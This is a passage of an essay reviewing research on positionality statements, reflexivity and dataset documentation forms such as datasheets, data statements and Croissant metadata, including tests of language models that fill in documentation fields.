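The researchers say that their study does not evaluate datasheets, and the conditions were unfavourable. Participants got all the questions at once in a 15-page document, whether or not each one applied to them. Ten of the 14 also chose data that the company collects continuously, although the form is meant for datasets that rarely change.

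### Anonymity and objectivity in software engineering

Researchers who write positionality statements have more control over their documents than annotators or company engineers do, but they still have to satisfy reviewers. For *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024) sent an open-ended questionnaire to authors who had published on diversity and inclusion in software engineering. It went to 285 working addresses and received 21 replies. They also searched 131 papers from a review of that literature, and none used the words "positionality" or "reflexivity". One paper had a section called "Position Statement", and four others touched on the authors' position less directly. The papers go up to May 2020, so the search doesn't cover later practice.

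Most respondents who dealt with positionality did so indirectly, for example by assembling a varied team. One obstacle they mentioned was double-anonymous review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. A statement that the authors are Black women who have studied computing for 18 years could identify them. This explains the rarity of such statements in submissions better than their rarity in published papers, because a venue can let authors add them after acceptance, as FAccT does.

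de Sousa and colleagues also name the field's ideal of objectivity as an obstacle. They are probably right, and Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna found a similar preference for impartiality among people who build image datasets. But the difficulties they quote from respondents concern anonymity and not knowing how best to write a statement. The questionnaire may itself reflect the ideal, since it asks how researchers "avoid personal biases" that come from their perspective. It has no matching question about what that perspective helped them to see, which Harding would have wanted to know.

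### Time, mandate and a second profession

The most recent of these studies, *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), is about acting on concerns rather than documenting them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. All of them worked in a field devoted to stopping exploitation, so indifference is unlikely to explain their failures to act.

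Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify several points at which a concern can get lost. People may not notice it. For example, an investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling. People may also notice a concern but decide that something else matters more, or want to act on it but be unable to. One researcher thought that a tool for assessing forced-labour risk required time with the people who would use it, but the researcher's fellowship provided neither the resources nor the contacts, and the prototype remained unfinished. Even a concern that shapes a system can disappear later, for instance when staff leave and nobody maintains the tool.

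Another team considered collecting photographs of workers to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline practitioners were in favour, but the team decided the risk to workers was too great. A form that describes only what a dataset contains would not record this decision, because the photographs were not collected. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend documenting the concerns people raised and the alternatives they rejected.

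They also separate reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself, which is close to the difference between reflection and reflexivity. A developer of intelligence tools who audited data for errors was reflecting within the framework. A researcher who worked with police and border agencies reflected on the framework itself by questioning the agencies' idea of vulnerability, since no man can be highly vulnerable if the term covers only women and children.

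Whether people could act on their concerns depended on at least three conditions:

- **Time and resources.** The team that rejected photographs credited the "luxury of time" at its research institute. Other researchers had no such slack.
- **Experience of more than one professional setting.** Reflexivity was most visible among people who had moved between, say, academia and law enforcement, or who had sustained contact with affected people.
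- **Mandate and continuity.** A researcher at an international organisation could refuse to give victims' data to the police because the unit's job was protection. Decisions also lasted longer if some organisation took over the tool.

The evidence that time and mandate matter is fairly direct, since people described what had stopped or helped them. The evidence for moving between professions is weaker, because people who already question their field may be more likely to leave it for another. Not everyone needs such a move to begin reflecting, as a manager with a career in commercial technology readily admitted to having "a lot of blind spots".

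### Different people, different remedies

| Study | Who answered | Their power over the data | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli and colleagues, 2021 | Data workers, managers, computer vision practitioners | Clients set the categories; workers apply them | Many actors, conflicting purposes, burden, unintelligible documents |
| Miceli and colleagues, 2022 | The same two companies, workers in Syria, clients | Much the same; managers and clients also control access to records | Extra work, clients' wishes, restricted access |
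| Heger and colleagues | Practitioners at a technology company | Considerable, but often over one stage only | No reward, unclear audience, little contact between stages |
| de Sousa and colleagues | Academic researchers | Control of their own studies, within the rules of review | Anonymity, uncertainty about method, the ideal of objectivity |
| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | Developers, researchers, advisers | Depends on funding and mandate | Too little time, a single professional outlook, no mandate or continuity |

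Lack of time or reward comes up in every study except the one on software engineering. Split knowledge and uncertainty about the reader both appear at the labeling companies and at the technology company. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent rows would be, because the two studies by Miceli and colleagues share fieldwork and quote the same remark by Eva about holding clients to account.

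Similar obstacles can also need different remedies. The data scientists in Heger's study could have asked a colleague about the data, so clearer instructions and some credit for the work might help them. A better questionnaire would do little for an annotator who cannot open the project file. That annotator needs access to the file, and probably some protection if the client is displeased.

Interviews are good for uncovering explanations like these. Emmanuel's account shows step by step how a deadline can prevent documentation, which a count of missing datasheets could not show. But "no time" is a respectable excuse, and someone who simply did not want the client to read something might also give it. To find out how much lack of time matters, a company could give some teams paid hours for documentation and compare their records with other teams'.

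The interviews provide very little evidence of how common any of this is. Heger's 11 datasheets were not a random sample, since all came from one company and some participants recruited others. Even if they had been, finding one detailed datasheet among 11 would give a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 41% for the true share of detailed datasheets. In the software-engineering survey, about 93% of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been the ones who already knew what positionality meant.

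None of the studies measures whether reflexivity made a dataset or a system better. The team that decided against photographs had a sensible reason, but nobody has checked whether the people who used the tool were safer without photographs. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no workers or survivors.

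## What positionality statements in published papers say

Interviews reach a few dozen people at a time, and people who care little about the subject may never reply. Published papers are easier to study because anyone can read every positionality statement a conference has printed. Schroeder and colleagues read every statement from the first seven years of FAccT to see which aspects of their identity authors commonly disclose and how far they discuss the possible effects on their research.

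### What FAccT asked authors to write

Positionality statements became much more common at ACM FAccT in 2024, which Schroeder and colleagues attribute to the programme chairs recommending them that year. In its call for papers, the conference strongly encouraged authors to describe the ethical concerns they had dealt with, how their background and experiences shaped the work, and what harm the paper might do after publication. Authors who covered all three could have an extra page.

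That offer probably produced some thin statements. Anyone who wanted to use the page to explain how a study protected its participants also had to put something under positionality, and a sentence about gender and nationality is the quickest thing to write. The organisers also warned that they would reject papers that identified their authors, with no exception for positionality statements. A team with something specific to say therefore had a good reason to stay vague, at least until its paper was accepted.

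A large number of thin statements does not show that the recommendation failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 papers had a statement before the recommendation and 10 of them discussed an effect on the work. Afterwards, 100 papers have one and 25 discuss an effect. The share of useful statements has fallen from 50% to 25%, but their number has risen from 10 to 25. The drawback is that 75 papers, up from 10, now disclose personal information about their authors without discussing how it affected the work.

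FAccT has asked for less since then. ACM FAccT (2025) told authors they "may include" a short statement, but not in the anonymous submission. That guide dates from April 2025, two months before Schroeder and colleagues published their paper, so the published paper cannot have prompted the change, although the organisers may have heard about the results earlier. ACM FAccT (2026) added a link to a blog post on the tradeoffs of writing a statement. For the 2027 conference, ACM FAccT also links to British guidance on how to carry out the reflection.

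Schroeder and colleagues had recommended policies to protect researchers from risk, support for people whose fields have no reflexive tradition, and tests of whether such measures work. The links offer some support and making the statement optional offers some protection, but none of the guides mentions a test. In 2026, ACM FAccT set no limit on the extra pages that accepted papers could use for such statements, so lack of space is no longer an obstacle.

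The 2027 rules also let authors keep a positionality statement in the anonymous submission if it does not identify them. Reviewers may now see statements in some papers but not others, and they cannot tell whether a missing statement was never written or was left out because it would identify the authors. A reviewer who likes these statements could hold the absence against the authors in either case.

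FAccT is stricter about other disclosures. Since 2026, all authors have had to explain whether and how they used generative AI to prepare their paper, and the organisers can reject a submission without review if it lacks this explanation. RESPECT, another ACM conference, does require positionality statements because, according to its *AI Statement*, all knowledge is socially situated.

### A list of identities and an account of decisions

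*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) analyses 416 papers from the FAccT conference to find out how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic its research is. The researchers write, "We identify as males from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran, and Italy." They say they are writing in the United Kingdom, mostly as academic and industry researchers, in fields from privacy to urbanism. They call positionality essential to understanding their "lens on data collection and analysis", but do not describe anything it led them to notice or miss.

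Readers can only guess how the authors' backgrounds affected the study. A researcher from Indonesia or Iran might quickly notice that a conference neglects most of the world, or might have spent a whole career in British universities and think much as colleagues there do. The team was also replicating an earlier study's method, so their backgrounds may have made little difference to the counts. If they believed this, it would have been the most useful thing to tell readers.

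*Punchlines Unbound* (2026), a study of comedy in social virtual reality, describes its researchers' differing experience with the setting. The first author, who collected all the data, began as an outsider and spent nine months with a comedy community on the platform VRChat, eventually performing on stage. One co-author had never used social virtual reality and "questioned taken-for-granted assumptions". Another, with long experience of VRChat, assessed whether the team's interpretations of its culture were plausible.

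Readers learn why the comedians might have trusted the first author, and which colleague was in a position to catch which kind of mistake. They also learn where to be suspicious, since a person who has performed with a community for months may have grown fond of it. The statement doesn't mention anyone's race, gender or nationality. Its main omission is an example of an interpretation that the team dropped because a colleague objected, so readers can't tell whether the team's checks changed anything.

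In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a participatory study of values in AI, the researchers write that they learned to think about values mainly through academic discourse, "potentially limiting our sensitivity" to people who express values more intuitively. If the participants seem to hold only values that they can defend in an argument, this disclosure gives readers reason to suspect that the researchers missed others.

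The same researchers then write that most of them identify as White Europeans, and that this shapes how they prioritise values such as reliability, privacy and safety. They do not say whether it leads them to rank privacy higher or lower, or compared with whom. Anyone counting good statements would do better to judge each disclosure separately, because a single verdict on the whole paragraph would hide differences between disclosures.

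Schroeder and colleagues are particularly concerned that readers may rely on stereotypes when a statement discloses researchers' identities without discussing them. If the toxic-comment team reports only that it consists of two white men and an Asian American woman, a reader may assume that the woman was the one who worried about harassment. Such guesses are likely to be poor. When Cambo and Gergle grouped annotators of Wikipedia comments by demographic traits, members of the same group showed little consistency in how they labeled. Schroeder and colleagues studied statements rather than their readers, so they could not show how often readers make such assumptions.

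### Identity in place of a reason

Schroeder and colleagues also found authors who invoke identity to excuse methodological choices. The toxic-comment team could write, "As native speakers of English, we limited our dataset to English." That sentence would leave out that the team used an English archive because it was large and free, and that it could have hired people who read Spanish. The authors' first language explains why English was convenient, but it doesn't justify the restriction.

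*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of methods for imagining the future of technology, describes its four authors as a predominantly non-BIPOC team, meaning that most of them are not Black, Indigenous or people of color. The paper says they therefore described rather than prescribed how marginalized communities use these methods, and quoted directly where appropriate.

The authors connect their race to how they reviewed the studies, which is better than only listing traits. But if close quotation is the best way to review this literature, any team should use it, whatever its race. And if these studies needed critical assessment like the others in the review, the authors' race was a weak reason to hold back. Outsiders do have more reason to fear misreading something, so extra caution may have been sensible. The authors could have settled the matter by asking someone from one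 of these communities to check a draft of the section.

FAccT tells authors to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text, not in the statements at the end of a paper. This advice is reasonable but hard to apply to the best statements, because the more closely authors connect their position to their decisions, the more the result resembles a methods section. A sentence such as "We could not read some of the comments, so we hired people who could" could go in either place. Reviewers will see it if it is in the main text. Placement alone does little, though, since *WEIRD FAccTs* and *Punchlines Unbound* both put their statements under methodology.

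### Silence about employers

If one of the three computer scientists also works for a company that sells moderation software, her job may influence whether the paper considers human moderators as an alternative, just as her gender may influence how she reads a particular comment. Schroeder and colleagues found notably little reflection on how industry affiliations might affect research, even among authors who disclosed other things about themselves.

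Some authors may think that naming their employer under the title already deals with its influence on the work. FAccT also has a separate statement of competing interests, in which authors list funding, dual affiliations and other outside interests. Neither the affiliation nor the statement requires them to consider how the employer's interests affected the work. Other authors may have considered this and decided not to publish their conclusions. An employee who thinks that the company's products narrowed the study takes a risk by writing that where the company will read it. An analyst who has only the published statement cannot tell these cases apart.

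Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues wanted ACM FAccT itself to be more open about its relations with industry. The conference does publish disclosures from its steering committee. One member is a principal researcher at Microsoft and has an unpaid association with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Another reports a grant from a technology ethics lab run by Notre Dame and IBM, and adds that it "does not play a role in any aspect of research or publishing". Outsiders can check the employers and grants but not this assurance.

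In *Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements*, Glessmer relays Savolainen and colleagues' comparison between positionality and financial conflicts of interest. Most journals require authors to disclose financial conflicts because they regard financial motives as too strong to leave to self-reflection. A venue could likewise require all authors to disclose their employers and funders, and let them decide what else to reveal. It would still have to encourage authors to discuss how those ties affect their research, because a list of funders does not explain that.

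Positionality statements can also disclose ties to institutions other than companies. Raman and colleagues write that they have all belonged to elite research institutions, and that they "gain power from the very systems we seek to resist". This is franker than most declarations of interest, but they do not identify the labs, so readers cannot tell which systems gave them what kind of power.

### Eleven years of statements at CHI

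Authors in human-computer interaction (HCI), like those in fairness research, seldom discuss how the position they disclose influenced their research. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025) report this in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, for which they reviewed the positionality and reflexivity statements in eleven years of papers from CHI, the field's leading conference, and surveyed 75 HCI researchers. They also report that researchers often regard the statements as a box-ticking exercise.

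The CHI review makes it less likely that FAccT's 2024 recommendation fully explains why authors leave out how their traits affected the work, since authors did the same at another conference over a much longer period. Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because HCI has more qualitative researchers, who are used to writing about themselves. Authors may find it much easier to name a trait than to work out how it affected the research.

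The survey is good evidence that complaints about box-ticking are widespread, but it doesn't show how many positionality statements deserve them. Researchers who call other people's statements box-ticking have usually seen only the finished paragraphs, and some of those may summarize careful work poorly. Researchers with strong feelings about positionality were probably also more willing to answer the survey.

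Singh and colleagues found that statements often appear only in more sensitive areas of research. This is understandable, since readers are more likely to wonder who wrote a paper on disability than who wrote one on keyboard layouts. But it gives the impression that the researcher matters only in some subjects. The toxic-comment team might include a statement in a paper about dialect and omit one from a paper about a faster classifier, even though it would have trained that classifier on the same labels.

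Several established qualitative researchers also have a low opinion of positionality statements. *Author response to commentaries on H is for Human* (2026), part of a dispute about how to judge qualitative work in HCI, says that Nardi and Dourish scorn reflexivity that amounts to supplying such a statement. It also says that researchers have "weaponised" methodology, including in the name of reflexivity, and describes Rode's account of reflexivity as a general phenomenon that runs through fieldwork, analysis and writing.

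McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, also think that reflexivity is at risk of becoming a procedure. They want authors to focus more on how they arrived at their understanding and less on who they are. Most of their evidence, however, is about how researchers defend qualitative work with measures of inter-rater reliability, the agreement between people who code the same material. They analysed 919 publications that cite a well-known article on inter-rater reliability and read some of them closely. Their findings make it plausible that researchers use positionality statements in a similarly defensive way, but they did not measure this.

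*Rigor in AI* (2025) lists positionality statements among the ways to promote "normative rigor", meaning that researchers make explicit the values and goals that shape their work, which lets other people put the results in context. Singh and colleagues argue that statements may be valuable but should not serve as markers of methodological rigour. Both can be right. Writing a statement may promote rigour by leading a team to notice an assumption, but reviewers who treat a statement as proof of rigour will also reward teams that noticed nothing.

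### Who takes the risk of disclosure

The risk of publishing a positionality statement depends heavily on who writes it. A man who discloses that he is straight and white can expect few consequences. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) relays the concern that compulsory statements can force marginalized people to expose stigmatized parts of their identities, which can do lasting damage to their lives and careers. Papers also stay online for decades, so an author has to consider how future governments, as well as present colleagues, might react to the disclosure.

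*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found that only a minority of the papers it covered reported positionality, often by disclosing the researchers' own marginalized identities. The researchers with the most to lose from disclosure may already be doing much of it. Membership in a group can be relevant when a team studies that group, and disclosing it may win readers' trust. It can also lead readers to treat position as something that only minorities have, while researchers from the majority pass as neutral.

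*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* argues that a positionality statement need not list identities at all, and suggests that political beliefs, views about knowledge and disciplinary training sometimes matter more. Dunnett and Glessmer (2025) reach a similar position in *Positionality statements in engineering education*. They point out that European law and culture around personal information make many common disclosures problematic, and that disclosure burdens some authors more than others. They propose that authors reflect on the impact of their identities but publish only their conclusions.

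*Data Visualization Influencers* (2026), a study of propagandist charts on X, withholds some aspects of its two authors' identities because of the topic and the changing situation around immigration and human rights in the United States. It does report that they are early in their careers, that federal funding cuts in 2025 affected their department, and that neither agrees politically with the claims in the charts. Readers probably need that last fact most, because whatever their race or immigration status, the authors may have been quicker to see deception in these charts than in charts they agreed with.

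Team size also affects how much a statement reveals about each author. Raman and colleagues, a team of three, could disclose that one of them is queer without saying which one. If there were only two authors, a colleague would have an even chance of guessing correctly, and one who knew either author well could be certain.

Readers do sometimes lose useful information when a statement leaves out identity. When the toxic-comment team writes "None of us speaks African American English", it discloses a gap in its abilities at almost no personal risk. If one member did speak the dialect, the team would have a better claim to understand the comments, but reporting it might reveal her race. Outsiders can therefore often disclose their position with the least risk, and they also have the most to explain. If a conference asked only outsiders for statements and all of them complied, readers could infer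 that anyone without a statement was an insider.

The team could avoid some of this by describing what it did. From "A fluent speaker of the dialect checked every label", readers learn what they need to know without learning whether the speaker was an author, a colleague or an annotator. *Considering Contribution Statements* treats positionality statements as mainly explaining why researchers did the work, and contribution statements as describing how they did it and who did what. Many readers of a dataset will find it more useful to know who wrote the definition and who checked the labels than why the authors care about the subject. Naming the person who did each task would bring back the risk if the task itself reveals an identity.

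### Reflexive work that nobody wrote down

Anyone who analyses positionality statements can count only what authors chose to write. In the software engineering survey by de Sousa and colleagues, for instance, most respondents said they had applied positionality without writing a statement. Some may have overstated what they did, because it is easy to claim afterwards that one had thought about such things. But if even a few did apply it, a search of their papers for statements would miss that work.

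If the toxic-comment team replaced half its annotators but didn't explain why in the paper, an analyst would group it with teams that had never questioned their labels. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake, because a fluent writer can sit down just before the deadline and write a persuasive account of how the team's background shaped the project, even if nobody thought about it during the work.

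The reviews of FAccT and CHI provide strong evidence that many published statements do not explain how position affected the research, because this can be checked in the text, but much weaker evidence about how many researchers examined themselves. How much of their reflection researchers publish could also differ between fields. Anthropologists may write more about it because their reviewers expect it, while computer scientists who reflect just as much may cut it to make room for results.

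Records made during a project would help to close the gap. For *Data Visualization Influencers*, the researchers wrote extensive memos while coding and analysing the charts. An outsider who read the memos could look for a time when one of them noticed a reaction to a chart and went back to change its code. But the memos were partly a way of processing how it felt to study this material, and two early-career researchers who would not put some of their identities in print have good reason to keep them private.

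## What dataset documentation forms ask and how they are answered

Teams filling in a dataset documentation form answer questions that someone else chose, whereas researchers writing a positionality statement decide what to write about. The form can therefore prompt a team to report what it paid its annotators, even if the team would never have thought to mention it. Whether the form leads anyone to examine their own assumptions depends on the questions and on what counts as answering them.

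### What the forms ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* takes its idea from electronics, where each component has a sheet describing it. Its questions follow the life of a dataset: why people made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labeled it, what it is good for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The toxic-comment team would have to report the task it had in mind, its funder, and whether the data might upset readers.

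Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year. They tested them by writing datasheets for two datasets that other researchers had made, one of face photographs (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and one of film reviews sorted by sentiment. This was a reasonable way to find missing or redundant questions. But if outsiders can write a dataset's datasheet, its creators can presumably write one without examining themselves.

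The linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 for language data. Dataset creators use it to explain why they chose the texts, which varieties of a language the texts contain, and who wrote and annotated them. The annotator section also covers whoever wrote the annotation guidelines, so the three computer scientists would have to describe their own language background and that of the people they hired. This requirement comes closer to positionality than any question in the datasheet.

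The dataset nutrition label is modelled on food labels and is meant for people choosing a dataset. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it as emphasising facts that a data specialist can scan quickly, such as missing values, summary statistics and correlations. It has an advantage over the other two forms because a chart can reveal patterns the team never noticed, such as comments that mention African Americans being labelled "toxic" unusually often.

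| Form | Main questions | What the toxic-comment team would have to reveal | Who is supposed to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection, labeling, uses, distribution, maintenance | Its intended task, its funder and what it paid annotators | Mainly the dataset's creators |
| Data statement | Reasons for choosing the texts, language varieties, writers, annotators | That nobody who wrote the guidelines speaks African American English | Mainly readers, who judge whether results will carry over to other people |
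| Nutrition label | Measured properties of the data, with some description | How often comments about a group carry the "toxic" label | Mainly people deciding whether to use the dataset |

Of the three, the datasheet is the one whose creators claim most strongly that it prompts reflection. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to think about their "underlying assumptions" as well as risks and uses, which is close to asking for reflexivity. The label's designers also hope for reflection, but by the data specialist, who may discard or improve a bad dataset before using it. Even a very careful specialist could learn nothing about why the dataset's creators saw toxicity as a property of single comments.

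Some later forms ask more about people. CrowdWorkSheets, a form for data labeled by crowdworkers, asks how much annotators' identity and lived experience matter for the task. At least one of the tools that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed has a section on the creators' positionality. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), which presents the third version of the data statement, drew on discussions with five outside scholars, including specialists in sign languages.

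Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models, took a looser approach with GEM, a project on evaluating text generation. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) treats datasets as the result of their creators' subjective choices and offers free-text templates that "emphasize reflection". It also warns that standard documentation can make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. That is a real drawback if the form asks for a kind of writing that only some of them have learned.

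### Labels without reasons

A Microsoft documentation template contains several of the datasheet's questions about contents. One is "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?", followed by a request for a description. The toxic-comment team could reply, "Yes. Each comment is toxic or not toxic." This would fully answer the question without explaining why the team thought two labels were enough.

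Another question is about "errors, sources of noise, or redundancies". Suppose two annotators who speak African American English keep disagreeing with the other four. The team might, in good faith, list this disagreement as noise. The question doesn't require that reading, but nothing in its wording suggests another to a data scientist who has learned to treat disagreement as sloppy work.

The same could happen with the face images that Miceli and colleagues learned about at Action Data. A datasheet for the images could list the five ethnic categories, who collected the images and what those people were paid. But the form doesn't ask whether the supplier agreed with the categories, so a complete datasheet could still omit Eva's doubts.

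Gebru and colleagues expect people to adapt the datasheet to their field and organisation, so a company could add a question such as "Who chose the categories, and did anyone object?" This would suit their preference for factual questions over ones that require a legal judgement. But in a commercial project, the client who chose the categories will often also decide whether to include the question.

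### Two answers to one question

Near the beginning of a datasheet is the question of who created the dataset and on whose behalf. The toxic-comment team could answer:

> Three computer scientists at an American university, for their own research.

Or it could answer:

> We are three computer scientists at an American university. We chose the two labels and wrote the definition of "toxic", which nobody outside the team could change. None of us has worked as a moderator or speaks African American English. When two speakers of the dialect relabeled 50 comments from our pilot, they disagreed with us about nine, all of which we had labeled toxic. We then rewrote the instructions and hired annotators who speak the dialect.

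A reader learns far more from the longer answer. In it, the team identifies a group whose comments it was likely to get wrong, explains how it found this out, and acknowledges that outsiders had no say over the definition. The form doesn't require these details, because it asks only who made the dataset, and both answers include that.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduce datasets and found that more than 99% of them name a creator. Because nearly every team answers this question, the answer doesn't show which teams also examined their influence on the data.

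It would help somewhat if the form asked how the creators had influenced the dataset, because the short answer would no longer be enough. But the team could still write, "Our varied backgrounds gave us a range of perspectives," which answers the question without telling readers anything they can check. The team would find it harder to bluff if the form asked who had disagreed with them and what they changed as a result.

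The team would do better to answer briefly about file formats and give more detail about the definition, the annotators and the cut-off. The longer answer runs to 74 words. At that length, answering all 51 datasheet questions that Heger and colleagues used would take nearly 3,800 words, and few people would read to the end.

### What completed documents contain

Many dataset creators leave questions about their data unanswered. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) applied a checklist called the Documentation Test Sheet to the documentation of 100 datasets on four popular sites: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. Information on how to use the data was the most common. There was very little about how people had produced the data or would maintain them.

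These were some of the most popular datasets on the sites, so obscure ones are probably documented even less well. Most of the toxic-comment team's decisions would also appear in the missing part. Someone who downloads a file without learning that six annotators rated each comment, or that the team averaged their ratings, can hardly ask why the team chose an average.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe two other quantitative studies that found the same unevenness on Hugging Face and at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. On Hugging Face, the most popular datasets usually had a completed dataset card, but the great majority of datasets had none or a mostly empty one. People wrote much more about the structure and function of their data than about social or ethical matters, which they covered briefly or skipped.

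The papers that Arda and colleagues examined appear better documented. The researchers compared each paper with the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Ten fields hold basic facts and 20 concern responsible AI. On average, the papers contained information for 19.2 fields. More than 90% discussed limitations and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter reported when the creators had collected the data or what was missing from the collection.

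The high figure for limitations is weak evidence of careful documentation, because it counts a paper that says only that its data are all in English the same as one that explains which harmless comments its annotators misread. Authors also know that reviewers expect a passage on limitations, but few reviewers will ask in which months the comments were gathered. Those dates matter for toxicity because a phrase can change from an insult to a joke, or the reverse, within a few years.

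An analyst looking for reflexivity has to judge what people wrote, not only whether they wrote something. *Evaluating Structured Documentation as a Tool for Reflexivity in Dataset Development*, the May 2026 audit, therefore combines thematic analysis, in which people read passages and sort them by theme, with corpus analysis, a search for word patterns across a body of text. It also proposes further questions for the datasheet.

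Combining word searches with human reading makes sense because each can correct the other's mistakes. A search for words such as "power", "bias" and "positionality" would miss the toxic-comment team's longer answer, which contains none of them, but would find "We take bias and power seriously", which reports nothing the team did. A human reader would see the difference at once, but reading thousands of documents takes a long time, and two readers may disagree about whether a passage examines an assumption or only mentions one.

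### Many tools, little evidence

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues searched academic databases and the wider web in February 2025 and selected 59 publications for review, 51 of which proposed a tool for documenting datasets. Thirty-one of the 51 tools dated from 2022 to 2024. When three of the researchers independently screened a sample of 20 items for inclusion, their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.29), and they needed two more rounds to reach a kappa of 1.

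They identify four patterns in how the tools' creators think about documentation, each of which may discourage people from adopting the tools.

The creators of documentation forms disagree about what documentation is for. Some want the people who make a dataset to reflect on it. Others want users to be able to scrutinise it, and a third group wants to repair an infrastructure in which datasets are badly maintained and hard to trace. All of them mention transparency and accountability, but each goal would require different work from the toxic-comment team. The team would debate its definition of toxicity to prompt reflection, produce charts to help users scrutinise the dataset, and appoint someone to answer emails about it in later years to help repair the infrastructure.

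**The tools are too general.** They tend to reflect the needs of the researchers who designed them. Thirty of the proposals do not mention involving users or other affected people in the design. Most of the rest describe asking these people for their views, but only two explain how those views influenced the tool.

Every documentation tool gives somebody more work, even when it automates part of the job. The tools' creators say little about this labour, and few specify which organisation will pay for it. Earlier interviews at labeling companies and a technology company showed what happens when no organisation pays.

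**Integration is left for later.** Creators hope that their tool will fit into existing software, regulation and habits, but rarely show how.

The disagreement about purpose matters most for reflexivity because Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the proposals for reflective tools did not test whether the questions made anyone more reflexive or the datasets any better. Other researchers later studied some of the widely used tools. The proposals for tools that support scrutiny also gave no evidence that users analysed datasets faster or more effectively. The datasheet's claim to encourage reflection was therefore plausible but untested at first, and many later forms repeated both the claim and the questions.

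The review describes the tools better than it explains why people ignore them. The researchers read what creators wrote about their tools but did not ask practitioners why they had never used one, so the four barriers are informed guesses about causes. A form that nobody tested on users can still become popular if a conference requires it. All four researchers disclose that they trained in human-computer interaction, and they address much of their advice to that field. A labour economist reading the same 59 publications might have put unpaid work first.

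Legal requirements may do more than the design of the forms to get developers to adopt dataset documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a California act that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on the composition, provenance and processing of their training data. A developer can meet such a requirement with facts alone. For example, it would have to say where the comments in its dataset came from, but not why it believed that strangers could judge them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

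### Letting a program fill in the form

Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the datasheet because this would "run counter to our objective" of making creators reflect. Others have automated documentation anyway, at least in part. Of the 51 tools in the review, 25 rely on people to write the documentation, 17 combine human writing with software, and nine are almost fully automatic. The last two kinds have become more common as language models have improved.

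The main argument for automating documentation is the number of datasets. According to Arda and colleagues, Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, and people added over 32,000 a month in 2025. If documenting each one took five hours, as it did for the most careful participant in Heger's study, a month's new datasets would require 160,000 hours, or full-time work for about a thousand people.

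The work of documenting datasets by hand can be divided among the teams that build them. A team that spent months building a dataset can spare five hours to describe it, and it knows things that aren't written in any file. The argument that there are too many datasets to document by hand is much stronger for those whose makers have moved to other jobs, where the choice is between an automatic description and none.

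*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) used language models to find out who annotated a dataset, how they validated the labels and what effects the data might have on society. It also used them to assign each collection process to one of several predefined types. The type "web archive" might be accurate for the toxic-comment data, but it would not show that moderators had already removed the worst comments.

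Arda and colleagues tested how well newer models fill in the Croissant fields. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete all 30 fields for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers then checked every entry against the paper. Each entry received at least three ratings, and the volunteers judged the entry fully correct in about 83% of the ratings. The researchers then used the corrected entries to compare 24 systems. A single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole paper attached did best, ahead of more elaborate systems that divided the work into steps.

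All the systems did worst on the long descriptive fields about responsible AI, where the relevant information is scattered through a paper and needs interpretation. People found these fields hard too. The volunteers' agreement was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on whether a dataset is continuously updated, but only 0.45 on how its creators had analysed their annotations. The toxic-comment team would have to explain its average and its cut-off of 2.5 in the field on annotation analysis.

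Models have improved since Sonnet 4.6, and they will probably close much of this gap. More accurate extraction would still not answer Gebru and colleagues' objection. In this test, the correct entry is whatever the paper states, or a blank if it states nothing. A perfect system would therefore return a blank if the team had never asked whether two labels were enough. It would also put the same three names in the creator field for both the short and the long answer to "who created the dataset?", although it might record the sentence about dialect speakers in a field about annotators.

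Blanks can be useful, however. The 102 checked papers gave no information for 36% of the responsible-AI entries, compared with 12% of the entries for basic facts. If a program told the toxic-comment team before release that its paper never describes the annotators, and someone on the team then had to write the missing passage, the automation would have caused some of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues feared it would prevent. Their objection is stronger when the program supplies a fluent paragraph for a person to approve. Arda and colleagues offer their system as a source of drafts for people to inspect and refine. Their volunteers had practised on a shared sample and knew that the researchers were checking their work, but an author rushing to meet a deadline may accept a draft without checking it.

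NeurIPS requires responsible AI metadata in the Croissant format with every dataset submitted in 2026, so authors now have to produce it by the submission deadline. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported trouble with their submission, mostly with hosting the data and producing the metadata. The requirement will certainly lead authors to complete more fields, but it also gives them a good reason to let software fill them in.

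*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, comes with both a Croissant metadata file and a datasheet. The Croissant file is the main point of entry, and reviewers can check it with the official validator. The datasheet follows Gebru and colleagues' structure and repeats the metadata's responsible AI material in prose, for reviewers who prefer a narrative. This is better documentation than most datasets have, but restating existing metadata gives researchers little reason to reconsider what they wrote there.

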